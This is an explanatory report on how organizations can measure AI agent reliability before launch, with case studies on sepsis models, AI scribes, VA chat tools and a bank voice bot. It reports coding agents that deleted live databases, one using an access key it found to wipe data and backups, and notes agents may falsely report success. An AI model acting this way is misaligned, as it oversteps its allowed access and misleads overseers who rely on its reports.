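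The agent makes half as many mistakes as the staff but still loses more patients. Staff mistakes may well be easier to catch, because an unsure clerk asks a colleague and a half-finished form is visibly incomplete, whereas an agent may report that everything went through when it didn't. To match the staff, the clinic would have to catch 80% of the agent's failures. If the agent's missed failures also take longer to surface than the staff's, and so do twice the damage, the clinic would have to catch 90%.

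Catching more failures costs money. Checking 200 referrals a day for two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, which is most of one person's job. The rule therefore favors cheap checks, such as software that compares the agent's reports with the specialists' queues, over having a person reread everything.

The average loss *L* is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. If one missed failure in 1,000 does 1,000 times as much damage as a typical one, it doubles the average loss. At one missed failure a day, the clinic has a 91% chance of seeing no such severe failure in a 90-day trial, and would then estimate the average loss at half its true value. So in addition to running the trial, the clinic should ask what the worst plausible failures would do, such as dropping the referral of a suicidal patient, and have a person handle those cases whatever the estimated average loss.

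To estimate the share of failures it misses, the clinic has to check referrals that seemed fine. It can pick some at random and phone the specialists to ask whether the referrals arrived. In the example, one referral in 200 goes missing unnoticed, so a check of 200 referrals has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. The clinic could also plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many its staff catch, although staff who know about the exercise will probably look harder than usual.

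This calculation also shows why the same agent can be acceptable in one job and not in another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. Having a person review an assistant's work before it takes effect lowers *m*, but only while they read it carefully, and experience with drug alerts suggests that people may stop doing so.

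### How many trials it takes

A clinic that sees no failures in a trial still doesn't know that the agent's failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The clinic can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* once that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

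The 3 in this rule, known as the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A clinic needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Working days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1,500 |

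The last three rows cover the range of accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues consider necessary for high-stakes work. A busy clinic could complete the count for the first of these rows, but the last would take six years, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. Each new model makes a new agent, so the clinic would have to restart the count unless it had good reason to think that the change did not affect the work.

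If the agent fails once, the clinic needs about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 6,300. If the clinic fixes the cause of a failure, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The trials also have to resemble the real work. Running the same 30 referrals 100 times each is less informative than running 3,000 different referrals, because the 30 may not include the kind of case the agent gets wrong. If an agent completed all 26 airline tasks in τ-bench without breaking a rule, that would only rule out a violation rate above about 11% on similar tasks, however often the researchers repeated them. Such a test can show that an agent is unsafe, as it did for GPT-5.5, which had a violation rate of 6.4%, but a clean result is weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters.

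Someone also has to check whether each trial succeeded, without relying on the agent's own report. If that takes five minutes per referral, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. Replaying old referrals in a test system takes less work, and the clinic can do it before any patient is at risk. But a replay leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice, such as a specialist's office not answering the phone. The usual solution is to test on old cases first and then release the agent in stages.

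A small practice with ten referrals a day would need more than a year to complete even 3,000 trials, so it would have to rely on evidence from other practices. That evidence is useful only if those practices use the same version of the agent for similar work and publish their failures. Otherwise, the small practice needs a check that catches enough of the agent's errors to make a higher failure rate tolerable.

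### When nobody knows how often people fail

A common objection is that organizations rarely know how often their own staff fail. Hospitals, for example, learn about many errors only through voluntary reports, which miss most errors. A manager might reasonably ask why an agent should have to prove that it is better than staff whose failure rate is unknown.

The objection is right about the facts, since even researchers who have tested people and agents on the same tasks have tested very few people. The healthcare worker in Chen and colleagues' study completed 13 of 15 tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Vendors who claim that an agent makes fewer errors than staff and critics who assume that people are more careful usually have no better evidence than this.

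But a clinic that doesn't know how often its staff lose referrals can often find out easily. It can take a random sample of last year's referrals and check whether each one reached the specialist, using the same definition of failure it plans to use for the agent. The agent in the example loses one referral in 200 after checking. If staff had lost none of 600 sampled referrals, the rule of three would put their rate below one in 200, and the agent would be worse. If they had lost 12, or one in 50, the agent would look much better, and the clinic would also have learned that its patients were already at risk.

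An organization that can't measure the old process can still calculate how often staff would have to make mistakes for the agent to be an improvement, and ask them whether that rate is believable. Clerks who handle 200 referrals a day would probably know whether they were losing one every day. Staff are less likely to know about errors that only show up months later, so their answer is weaker evidence for a task like choosing a drug dose.

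Comparing error rates also leaves out how likely errors are to happen together. Twenty clerks make different mistakes, and one may notice another's. Twenty copies of an agent run on the same model, so if it misreads a certain kind of form, every copy may misread it on every referral until somebody finds out. An agent with the same average loss as the staff can therefore have a higher risk of very large losses in a single week. A clinic that couldn't absorb those losses should require the agent to be more reliable than its staff.

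The clinic should measure its old process before it launches the agent, because the launch may make that process impossible to measure, as it did in Spokane.

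## What has gone wrong with AI systems already in use

Organizations have already launched AI systems without measurements of this kind, and a few left good records of what happened. Whether a launch was premature depends on the evidence at launch, so outsiders need documents that show what the organization knew then about the system's reliability, what the system did, and what followed.

Most publicized AI failures come without a record of what was checked beforehand, and sometimes an official investigator can't find one either. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS kept inconsistent records of its data checks for high-impact AI models (Bracken, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). If one of those models fails, a later reviewer may be unable to tell whether anyone should have expected it.

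Medicine has the best records, although the medical systems below only warn or draft, so they are not agents.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the EHR vendor, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from the data in their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it and used the scores to alert staff.

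Epic's evidence came from its own tests at three sites, where the model was rated between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure of how often a patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an independent study that compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The model was weak at distinguishing stays with sepsis from those without, with an AUC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

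Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, so they are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with detecting what a doctor already suspected.

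Michigan's result was not an isolated case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average accuracy of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that accuracy varied between hospitals from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic had reported.

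A hospital could have checked how well the model worked on its own patients by running it for a few months without showing doctors the alerts, then comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. Turning on the alerts without doing this can fairly be called premature. It is less certain that doing so caused harm. When the model misses a case, the doctor is no worse off than without the model, unless the doctor takes the lack of an alert as reassurance. But seven false alarms for every real case are likely to cause alert fatigue.

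Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

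| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.5 is guessing) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case that starts within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases the model could not score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

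The new version performed better than the old one at all four health systems. At Michigan, it would flag about 19% of patients to catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. The old version flagged 18% of stays to catch 33% of cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered somewhat different groups of patients and defined sepsis differently, but staff seem to get about as many alerts as before and considerably more useful ones.

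The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before the hospital had the result of a basic blood test. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores for these patients. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%, though a prediction could hardly have come early enough to help these patients.

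The study counted sepsis only when doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out any case that everybody missed. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

A score of 14 triggers an alert at Michigan but would mean little at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. Organizations were also slow to switch to the second version. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organizations still used the first.

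### Scribes that recorded the wrong drug

Ontario's approval of AI scribes is a clearer example of officials going ahead despite bad test results. In 2024 the province recommended 20 scribes to its doctors. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had designed the selection process with advice from OntarioMD and other health bodies, and evaluators had tested the products on simulated doctor-patient conversations.

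The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators found wrong, invented or missing information in the notes from most of the approved AI note-taking products. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important details about patients' mental health. The province approved all of the products even though eleven vendors had not supplied the independent security reports or certificates that the process required, and five had not supplied assessments of security threats and privacy.

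These figures count products rather than notes, so they don't distinguish a scribe that got one drug wrong in several conversations from one that got them all wrong. Stephen Crawford, the province's minister for procurement, pointed out that the errors arose while officials were reviewing the scribes, not in appointments with patients (quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*), so the auditor did not find 12 injured patients. But officials had the test results before they approved the products, when they could still have acted on the errors.

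The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. The auditor's findings show that the buyers were not disciplined, so the approval depended on doctors noticing mistakes. Testing the software alone can't show how often they do. Errors were common in the tests and a wrong drug is a serious error, so the word "premature" is justified even without a known injury.

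Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, has since found similar errors in English health records, with AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, 2026). The National Health Service was using 27 of these products, and none was regulated as a medical device.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes. They judged 1.47% of the sentences invented, and 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, about 26% of notes would contain an invention and 12% would contain a serious one. Inventions probably cluster in difficult conversations, in which case fewer notes are affected.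 The experiment also tested a range of setups rather than the commercial scribes that doctors buy, so it is hard to say how often this happens in practice.

AI scribes can misinterpret a conversation as well as mishear it. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Fox, Markham and colleagues that ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test conversation, a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as already applied. Better speech recognition would not have prevented this error, because the scribe misjudged which of the two statements counted.

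Omissions are more common than inventions and harder to catch. Asgari and colleagues measured an omission rate of 3.45%, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it compared. A doctor who reads "penicillin allergy" in a note may remember that nobody mentioned one. But if the note leaves out a patient's remark about suicidal thoughts, the doctor can only notice by remembering the remark unprompted, perhaps at the end of a long clinic.

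Clinicians' own reports are a weak measure of how accurate AI scribes are. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen the scribe invent something, such as a drug allergy or a blood pressure reading, but a clinician who signed an invented reading without noticing it would have answered no. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that errors at one medical group were infrequent, but the clinicians there audited their own notes. Both studies found that users wanted to keep checking each note, which is sensible but doesn't show how well they check.

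### Chat tools for veterans' medical notes

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which had lost thousands of orders in Spokane, treated two similar uses of AI differently. It classed its ambient scribe as high-impact, so the scribe required human oversight and testing before launch. VA also gave staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that could involve patient information. Staff used them to draft clinical notes and summarize patients' care, but VA did not class them as high-impact.

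The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The comparison is weak, because a search engine doesn't write text that a doctor can paste into a patient's record. Inspectors found 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 of them clinical. VA did not centrally check the prompts or the text they produced.

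VA also had no way to count how often staff used the tools for clinical work, and no label to mark a note as AI-written. Its system for reporting safety events had no category for AI. If a doctor had discovered that a popular prompt tended to leave out patients' allergies, VA could not have found the other notes written with that prompt.

The inspectors warned VA about the risk in January 2026. VA then improved contact between its AI teams and its patient safety center, and began working on a way for staff to report safety events involving AI. It also accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, one only in principle.

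The inspectors identified a danger but no injured patient. The tools may have been quite safe for drafting emails, but launching them for clinical notes looks premature, because VA's own rules required tests of a scribe that did almost the same job.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

The clearest failures of true agents come from programming, where people let them change real systems early on. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

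A worse case followed in April 2026 at a startup called PocketOS. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, came across an access key in the company's code during a routine task. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted it, and the backups were lost too. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

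In July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a developer's live database for the test copy and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data. Antipov's (2026) headline, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), comes from the agent's report.

These failures were at least easy to notice, because a missing database is obvious and the agent reported its mistake. But noticing an error quickly is little help if the damage takes nine seconds and nobody can undo it. The owners had relied on backups to limit the harm from any mistake, and in both cases the backups failed.

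Other reports are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season after being given access to a production server, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Accounts like these usually come from the person who lost the data, who has a reason to blame the software rather than their own settings.

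None of the accounts describes what the owners had tested beforehand, so these cases only partly meet the test for judging a launch. PocketOS may never have decided to give the agent access to its live database, because the agent found the key itself. But a company that hasn't checked what its agent can reach has no evidence that the agent's errors will be mild, and the danger was public knowledge after the Replit case. Using a coding agent was reasonable, but it was premature to let it run where it could reach both the live data and the backups.

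### A bank that cut jobs for a voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was taking some of its calls. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Staff gave a different account. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that call volumes were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the 45 jobs, and let the affected staff choose to stay.

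The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week but customers made 3,000 more than before, the staff would have been busier. The bank needed to know how many calls still reached its staff and how long they took. The bot probably handled the simplest calls, which would leave staff with longer calls on average.

The bank's own figure also looks too small to justify the cuts. If each call lasted ten minutes, 2,000 calls would take about 333 hours a week, the work of roughly nine full-time employees. The calls would fill the time of 45 people working 38 hours a week only if each lasted about 51 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it later admitted that it had not fully considered the needs of the business.

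The harm fell mainly on the staff, who spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs while taking extra calls. Callers probably waited longer too. The dispute was about how much work the bot removed, not how well it answered, so the evidence supports calling the job cuts premature, but not the bot's deployment. The bank could reverse its decision within weeks because it still employed the staff.

### Deployments that went better

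Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has taken more care with AI than most. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave them an AI tool that commented on a patient's record when asked. Penda's quality team then reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians were using the tool in only about 60% of visits.

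Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians had to read a red warning before continuing. During testing, the team found that dismissing one red warning could trigger another, so clinicians got a string of irrelevant pop-ups. The team fixed this and adjusted the threshold for red warnings to prevent alert fatigue.

The team then gave the new tool to only half of the clinicians, to compare the two groups. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be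 due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda, and others for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

A randomized trial at Penda's clinics followed, with mostly outside researchers. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They counted the patients whose treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

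The best estimate was that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. The AI model cost about four cents a patient, so if that estimate is right, Penda would pay about $8 in model fees for each failure prevented. But the results are also consistent with the tool making no difference. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool and concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

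The trial did find clearly better notes, which recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. This raises a doubt about the 2025 study, because its reviewers judged the quality of care from the notes, and a tool that reminds clinicians what to write can improve the notes more than the care.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a plan for each patient, read an AI model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then independently examined and treated every patient, so the AI's advice could not hurt anyone. University doctors who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results.

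The two clinical trials also offer some evidence that people filter AI advice poorly. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only about 20% of the warnings in full, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow them were unjustified.

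The experts rated another 4% of the red warnings as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda's earlier review had found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases, but by the rule of three the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. The two reviews don't contradict each other, because they covered different versions of the tool and different kinds of advice. Despite these findings and a smaller benefit than the first study suggested, Penda did not launch the tool too early. It had checked the advice, kept a clinician in charge and expanded the tool's use in a way that would show whether it worked.

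### Why incident collections cannot give failure rates

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, including a product that monitors agents, so it benefits if customers are worried. The cases may all be accurate, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents performed and how many failures went unreported.

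The failure rate depends on how many tasks the 188 cases came from and what share of failures companies publicize. If the cases came from a million tasks, the rate was one in 5,300. If they came from a billion, it was one in 5.3 million. If companies publicize only one failure in 100, those rates rise to one in 53 and one in 53,000. A hospital could reasonably use an agent that fails once in 5.3 million tasks, but it should not use one that fails once in 53.

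The failures that become public are also not typical. The press is more likely to report a deleted database than a referral that never arrived. Companies have reason to hide failures from customers, and they can't report the ones they haven't noticed. A collection of incidents will therefore understate the share of failures that are quiet, and quiet failures may do more harm in a hospital.

Incident reports are also a poor way to compare products. The PocketOS case, the July 2026 deletion and TechRadar's story all involved Anthropic's Claude models. This could be because those models are more likely than other models to cause such incidents, or only because many programmers use them.

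The results of surveys that ask companies whether an agent has ever gone "rogue" also depend on how much the companies use agents. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a company that gives it ten tasks each working day has about a 2.5% chance of an incident in a year, while a company that gives it 10,000 a day should expect about 25. If all companies used their agents more each year, the share reporting an incident could climb even if the agents were getting safer. "Rogue" could also mean anything from an unwanted email to a wiped server, and companies that sell protection against rogue agents often write the questions.

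Incident reports still show how things go wrong. A single well-documented case is enough to show that an agent may use a key it happens to find, or that backups may disappear along with the data. A company can check for both problems without knowing how common they are.

Measuring a failure rate requires counting the uses and checking a fair sample of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. That is only 4.7% of the notes, but it is enough if the physicians chose them at random. If they mostly rated notes that had annoyed them, the measured error rate would be too high. VA could check its chat tools the same way, but it would first have to label the notes they helped write.

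## Warning signs before and after launch

Collections of failures can't show how often agents fail, but the best-documented cases show what people could have noticed at the time. In Spokane, for example, anyone who read the launch plan could have counted the workarounds. The two tables below list signs like this that a board member, manager or front-line worker could check without technical training.

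All of these signs come from cases known to have gone wrong or had serious problems. Nobody has counted how often they also appear in launches that go well, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Seeing one is a reason to ask more questions, but it doesn't prove that a launch will fail.

### Before launch

| Sign | How to observe it | EHR evidence | Form with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date with no conditions attached | Ask which test results would move the date | VA dropped functions to keep Spokane's first date | The company announces a launch day before anyone has tested the agent on its own cases |
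| Temporary measures in place of essential functions | Count them, and ask who will carry out each one | Spokane planned 84 workarounds | Staff will finish by hand whatever the agent can't do "until the next version" |
| Savings booked or staff cut before results | Compare the budget with the date of the first results | Spokane's regional office wanted to cut 88 positions | Managers cut the clerks who would have caught the agent's errors |
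| Evidence only from the vendor, or from benchmarks unlike the work | Ask who tested the system on local cases, and who paid them | One vendor allegedly typed the 16 test codes into its software | The vendor has a benchmark score, but nobody has tried last year's referrals |
| No measured baseline | Ask for the present error rate and how somebody measured it | The benefit of order entry depends on how good the paper process was | Nobody knows how many referrals staff lose now |
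| Nobody can say what would stop the rollout | Ask three managers separately and compare their answers | VA officials said low readiness scores would not stop a launch | No error rate would lead anyone to switch the agent off |

Some hospital executives recognize these signs in their own early AI projects. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, John Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital said that "urgency sometimes outpaced our diligence" when the hospital signed up specialized AI vendors. Muhammad Siddiqui of Reid Health in Indiana said his organization had pursued interesting ideas before fully defining the problem. Neither executive mentioned any harm to patients. Aaron Miri of Baptist Health in Florida regretted being too cautious, as a hospital that stopped a project at every sign probably would too.

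The National Academy of Medicine commentary on health care AI suggests questions for hospitals to ask themselves. Can they test a vendor's claims on their own patients? Can they state a stopping criterion for each system in use, meaning a result, fixed in advance, that will cause them to switch it off? Have they ever turned down a system that worked technically but lacked clinical evidence? The commentary suggests that this last question may be the most revealing. A board member could get an answer quickly, though a hospital that has considered only two systems may have had no good reason to refuse either. The commentary gives no data on whether hospitals with good answers have better launches.

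### After launch

| Sign | How to observe it | EHR evidence | Form with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures lost at the switch | List the reports managers used before, and check which still arrive | A year later, Spokane had 13 of 103 measures fully available | The only figures left come from the agent's own log |
| Workarounds spreading | Watch people work, and ask what they teach new colleagues | Dutch staff typed an "x" in compulsory fields | Staff quietly redo the agent's work |
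| Patients or customers find errors first | Record who first noticed each error | Spokane patients asked about scans nobody had scheduled | Customers ask about refunds that the agent announced but never made |
| Problem reports falling because people have given up | Ask people who reported a problem whether it went away | Spokane staff described "ticket fatigue" | Staff stop flagging wrong answers because nothing changes |
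| Reviewers approving nearly everything | Time the reviews, and plant a few known errors | Doctors overrode as many as 96% of alerts | Staff approve an agent's request in seconds |
| Leaders' figures that disagree with the system's own | Take a count from the system on the day leaders report theirs | A VA official gave an average of 28 lost orders on a day when inspectors counted 522 | The vendor counts 200 referrals as sent, but the specialists received 190 |

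The three signs below have the best evidence, mostly because inspectors documented them in detail in Spokane. None of them, in the simple form the tables give, clearly separates bad rollouts from good ones.

### Temporary measures in place of essential functions

The evidence for this sign is unusually good because inspectors described Spokane's missing functions six months before the launch. But the number of gaps is a poor guide by itself. VA had no unresolved serious test failures when it launched at the next four hospitals, and staff there disliked the software about as much as Spokane's did. Temporary measures can also be a sign of good preparation. Seattle's children's hospital kept a way to get emergency drugs without the software, which Pittsburgh's children's hospital had lacked. Rinne, Brunner and colleagues interviewed 42 people at four US health systems that had recently changed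 their EHR (*Practices Supporting Electronic Health Record Transitions*, 2023). All four systems had booked fewer patients around the launch, and the interviewees were glad of it.

Pressure to install the software on time is not unusual either. One person told Rinne and colleagues that requests for more time to improve the system always met "backpressure" from people who had promised to install it.

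Spokane's temporary measures were less unusual than its plan for who would carry them out. The hospital was relying on many staff it had not yet hired and on outside doctors who already had long waiting lists. By contrast, at one of the health systems that Rinne and colleagues studied, a single urology department had at least 12 specially trained colleagues who saw no patients for the first week and only helped others use the software.

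Other research suggests that staffing matters. *Implementing electronic health records in hospitals* (Boonstra, Versluis and Vos, 2014) reviewed 21 studies and listed having enough staff and other resources among 19 things that help a hospital install an EHR. Most of the studies relied on interviews. One that it cites on staffing, by Weir and colleagues, tried to find what distinguished successful from unsuccessful installations, but it surveyed only 52 people at six hospitals, after the software was already in use. People who know that a project failed may remember it as short of staff.

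For each temporary measure, a manager should ask who will do the work, whether the organization has already hired that person, and whether anyone has tried the measure. These questions also apply when an agent's safety depends on staff checking its work "for now".

### Measures lost at the switch

VA OIG showed that the Spokane launch badly damaged the hospital's ability to track its own performance. Intermountain Healthcare, in the western US, shows that changing the software doesn't have to do this. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications, including a study that tracked 41 measures at Intermountain every month for six and a half years, before, during and after the change. The study also compared four hospitals and 39 clinics that had switched with two hospitals and ten clinics that hadn't yet.

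Some of Intermountain's figures got worse. Emergency department waits grew longer and took up to a year to recover. Blood pressure control among patients with diabetes worsened in all four regions with data and recovered in only two, after seven to 16 months. New patient visits and laboratory orders fell and had not recovered when the study ended. Without these measures, managers could easily have missed the drop in blood pressure control, because patients with high blood pressure usually feel fine.

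An organization that loses its measures therefore can't see harm, though harm may not be happening. The loss is still worth acting on, because most of the other signs are harder to check without measures.

It is also hard to tell how common the loss is. A hospital that has lost its figures can't publish a before-and-after study, so the published research leans toward hospitals that kept theirs. Miake-Lye and colleagues say many of the studies come from places with strong research departments. They found no peer-reviewed paper on the US military's change of EHR, which began in 2013.

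An organization that never measured its old process has the same problem from the first day. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* found no benefit from order entry in an adult intensive care unit, likely because the unit already had good standard order sets on paper and converted them. The same software might have helped a lot in a unit with a chaotic paper process. A clinic that buys a referral agent because it worked elsewhere could be in either position, and it won't know which unless it has counted its own lost referrals.

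### Problem reports that fall

Users of VA's new system filed more than 38,700 requests for help between its launch on October 24, 2020, and the end of March 2021, according to VA OIG's *Ticket Process Concerns and Underlying Factors Contributing to Deficiencies* (2022). That is about 240 a day, and roughly one for every patient the Spokane hospital served in the previous year.

Cerner's support staff couldn't see or reproduce the problems users reported. They closed requests ("tickets") before solving them, so the number of closed tickets was a misleading measure of progress. They also did not tell users what was happening. In early 2021, VA staff told Richard Stone, then acting head of VA's health service, that tickets went into a "black hole". Some were thinking of leaving VA after decades there. Others had stopped filing tickets and created workarounds instead.

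A fall in reports is normal, though, when a launch goes well. Miake-Lye and colleagues describe a large academic health system where reports about the safety of children's medication rose fivefold after a change of EHR and returned to their earlier level within three months. Most likely, people fixed the problems or learned to avoid them. But reports could fall in the same way at a hospital where staff had given up on reporting problems.

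When staff report fewer failures, a random check can help show whether fewer are happening or staff are reporting a smaller share. Suppose a clinic handles 4,000 referrals a month, of which 200 go wrong, and staff report 30% of the failures, or 60. Six months later they report 30. Perhaps only 100 referrals now go wrong and staff still report 30% of them, or perhaps 200 still go wrong and staff report only 15%. If somebody checks 400 referrals at random, they should find about 10 failures in the first case and about 20 in the second. These counts will vary somewhat by chance, but a manager who used them to decide between the two explanations would be right about nine times in ten.

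A quicker check is to phone 20 people whose tickets have been closed and ask whether the problem is solved. This would probably have exposed the trouble in Spokane within weeks. It can't reveal errors that users haven't noticed, because nobody files tickets about them.

### Signs that appear in most rollouts

Some of the most obvious signs of trouble are nearly useless as warnings because they appear in almost every launch. All four of the studies in Miake-Lye and colleagues' review that timed clinicians' work found that it suffered immediately after the switch. *Advancing the Science of Electronic Health Record Transitions*, a 2023 editorial, says that the difficulty for clinicians "seems universal". A single fixed launch day is not much of a warning either. The 17 hospitals that Barnett and colleagues compared with their neighbors all had one, NEJM Journal Watch reports, and deaths did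 not rise significantly. A launch date that will not be moved whatever the tests find is more worrying, but we can't tell from that study how many of the 17 hospitals had one.

Reviewers often approve things without checking them carefully. In two studies that Miake-Lye and colleagues reviewed, clinicians accepted only 7.5% to 13% of the software's alerts after switching to a new electronic health record. A high approval rate for an agent's requests could likewise mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. Developers can distinguish the two by planting known errors among the requests and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

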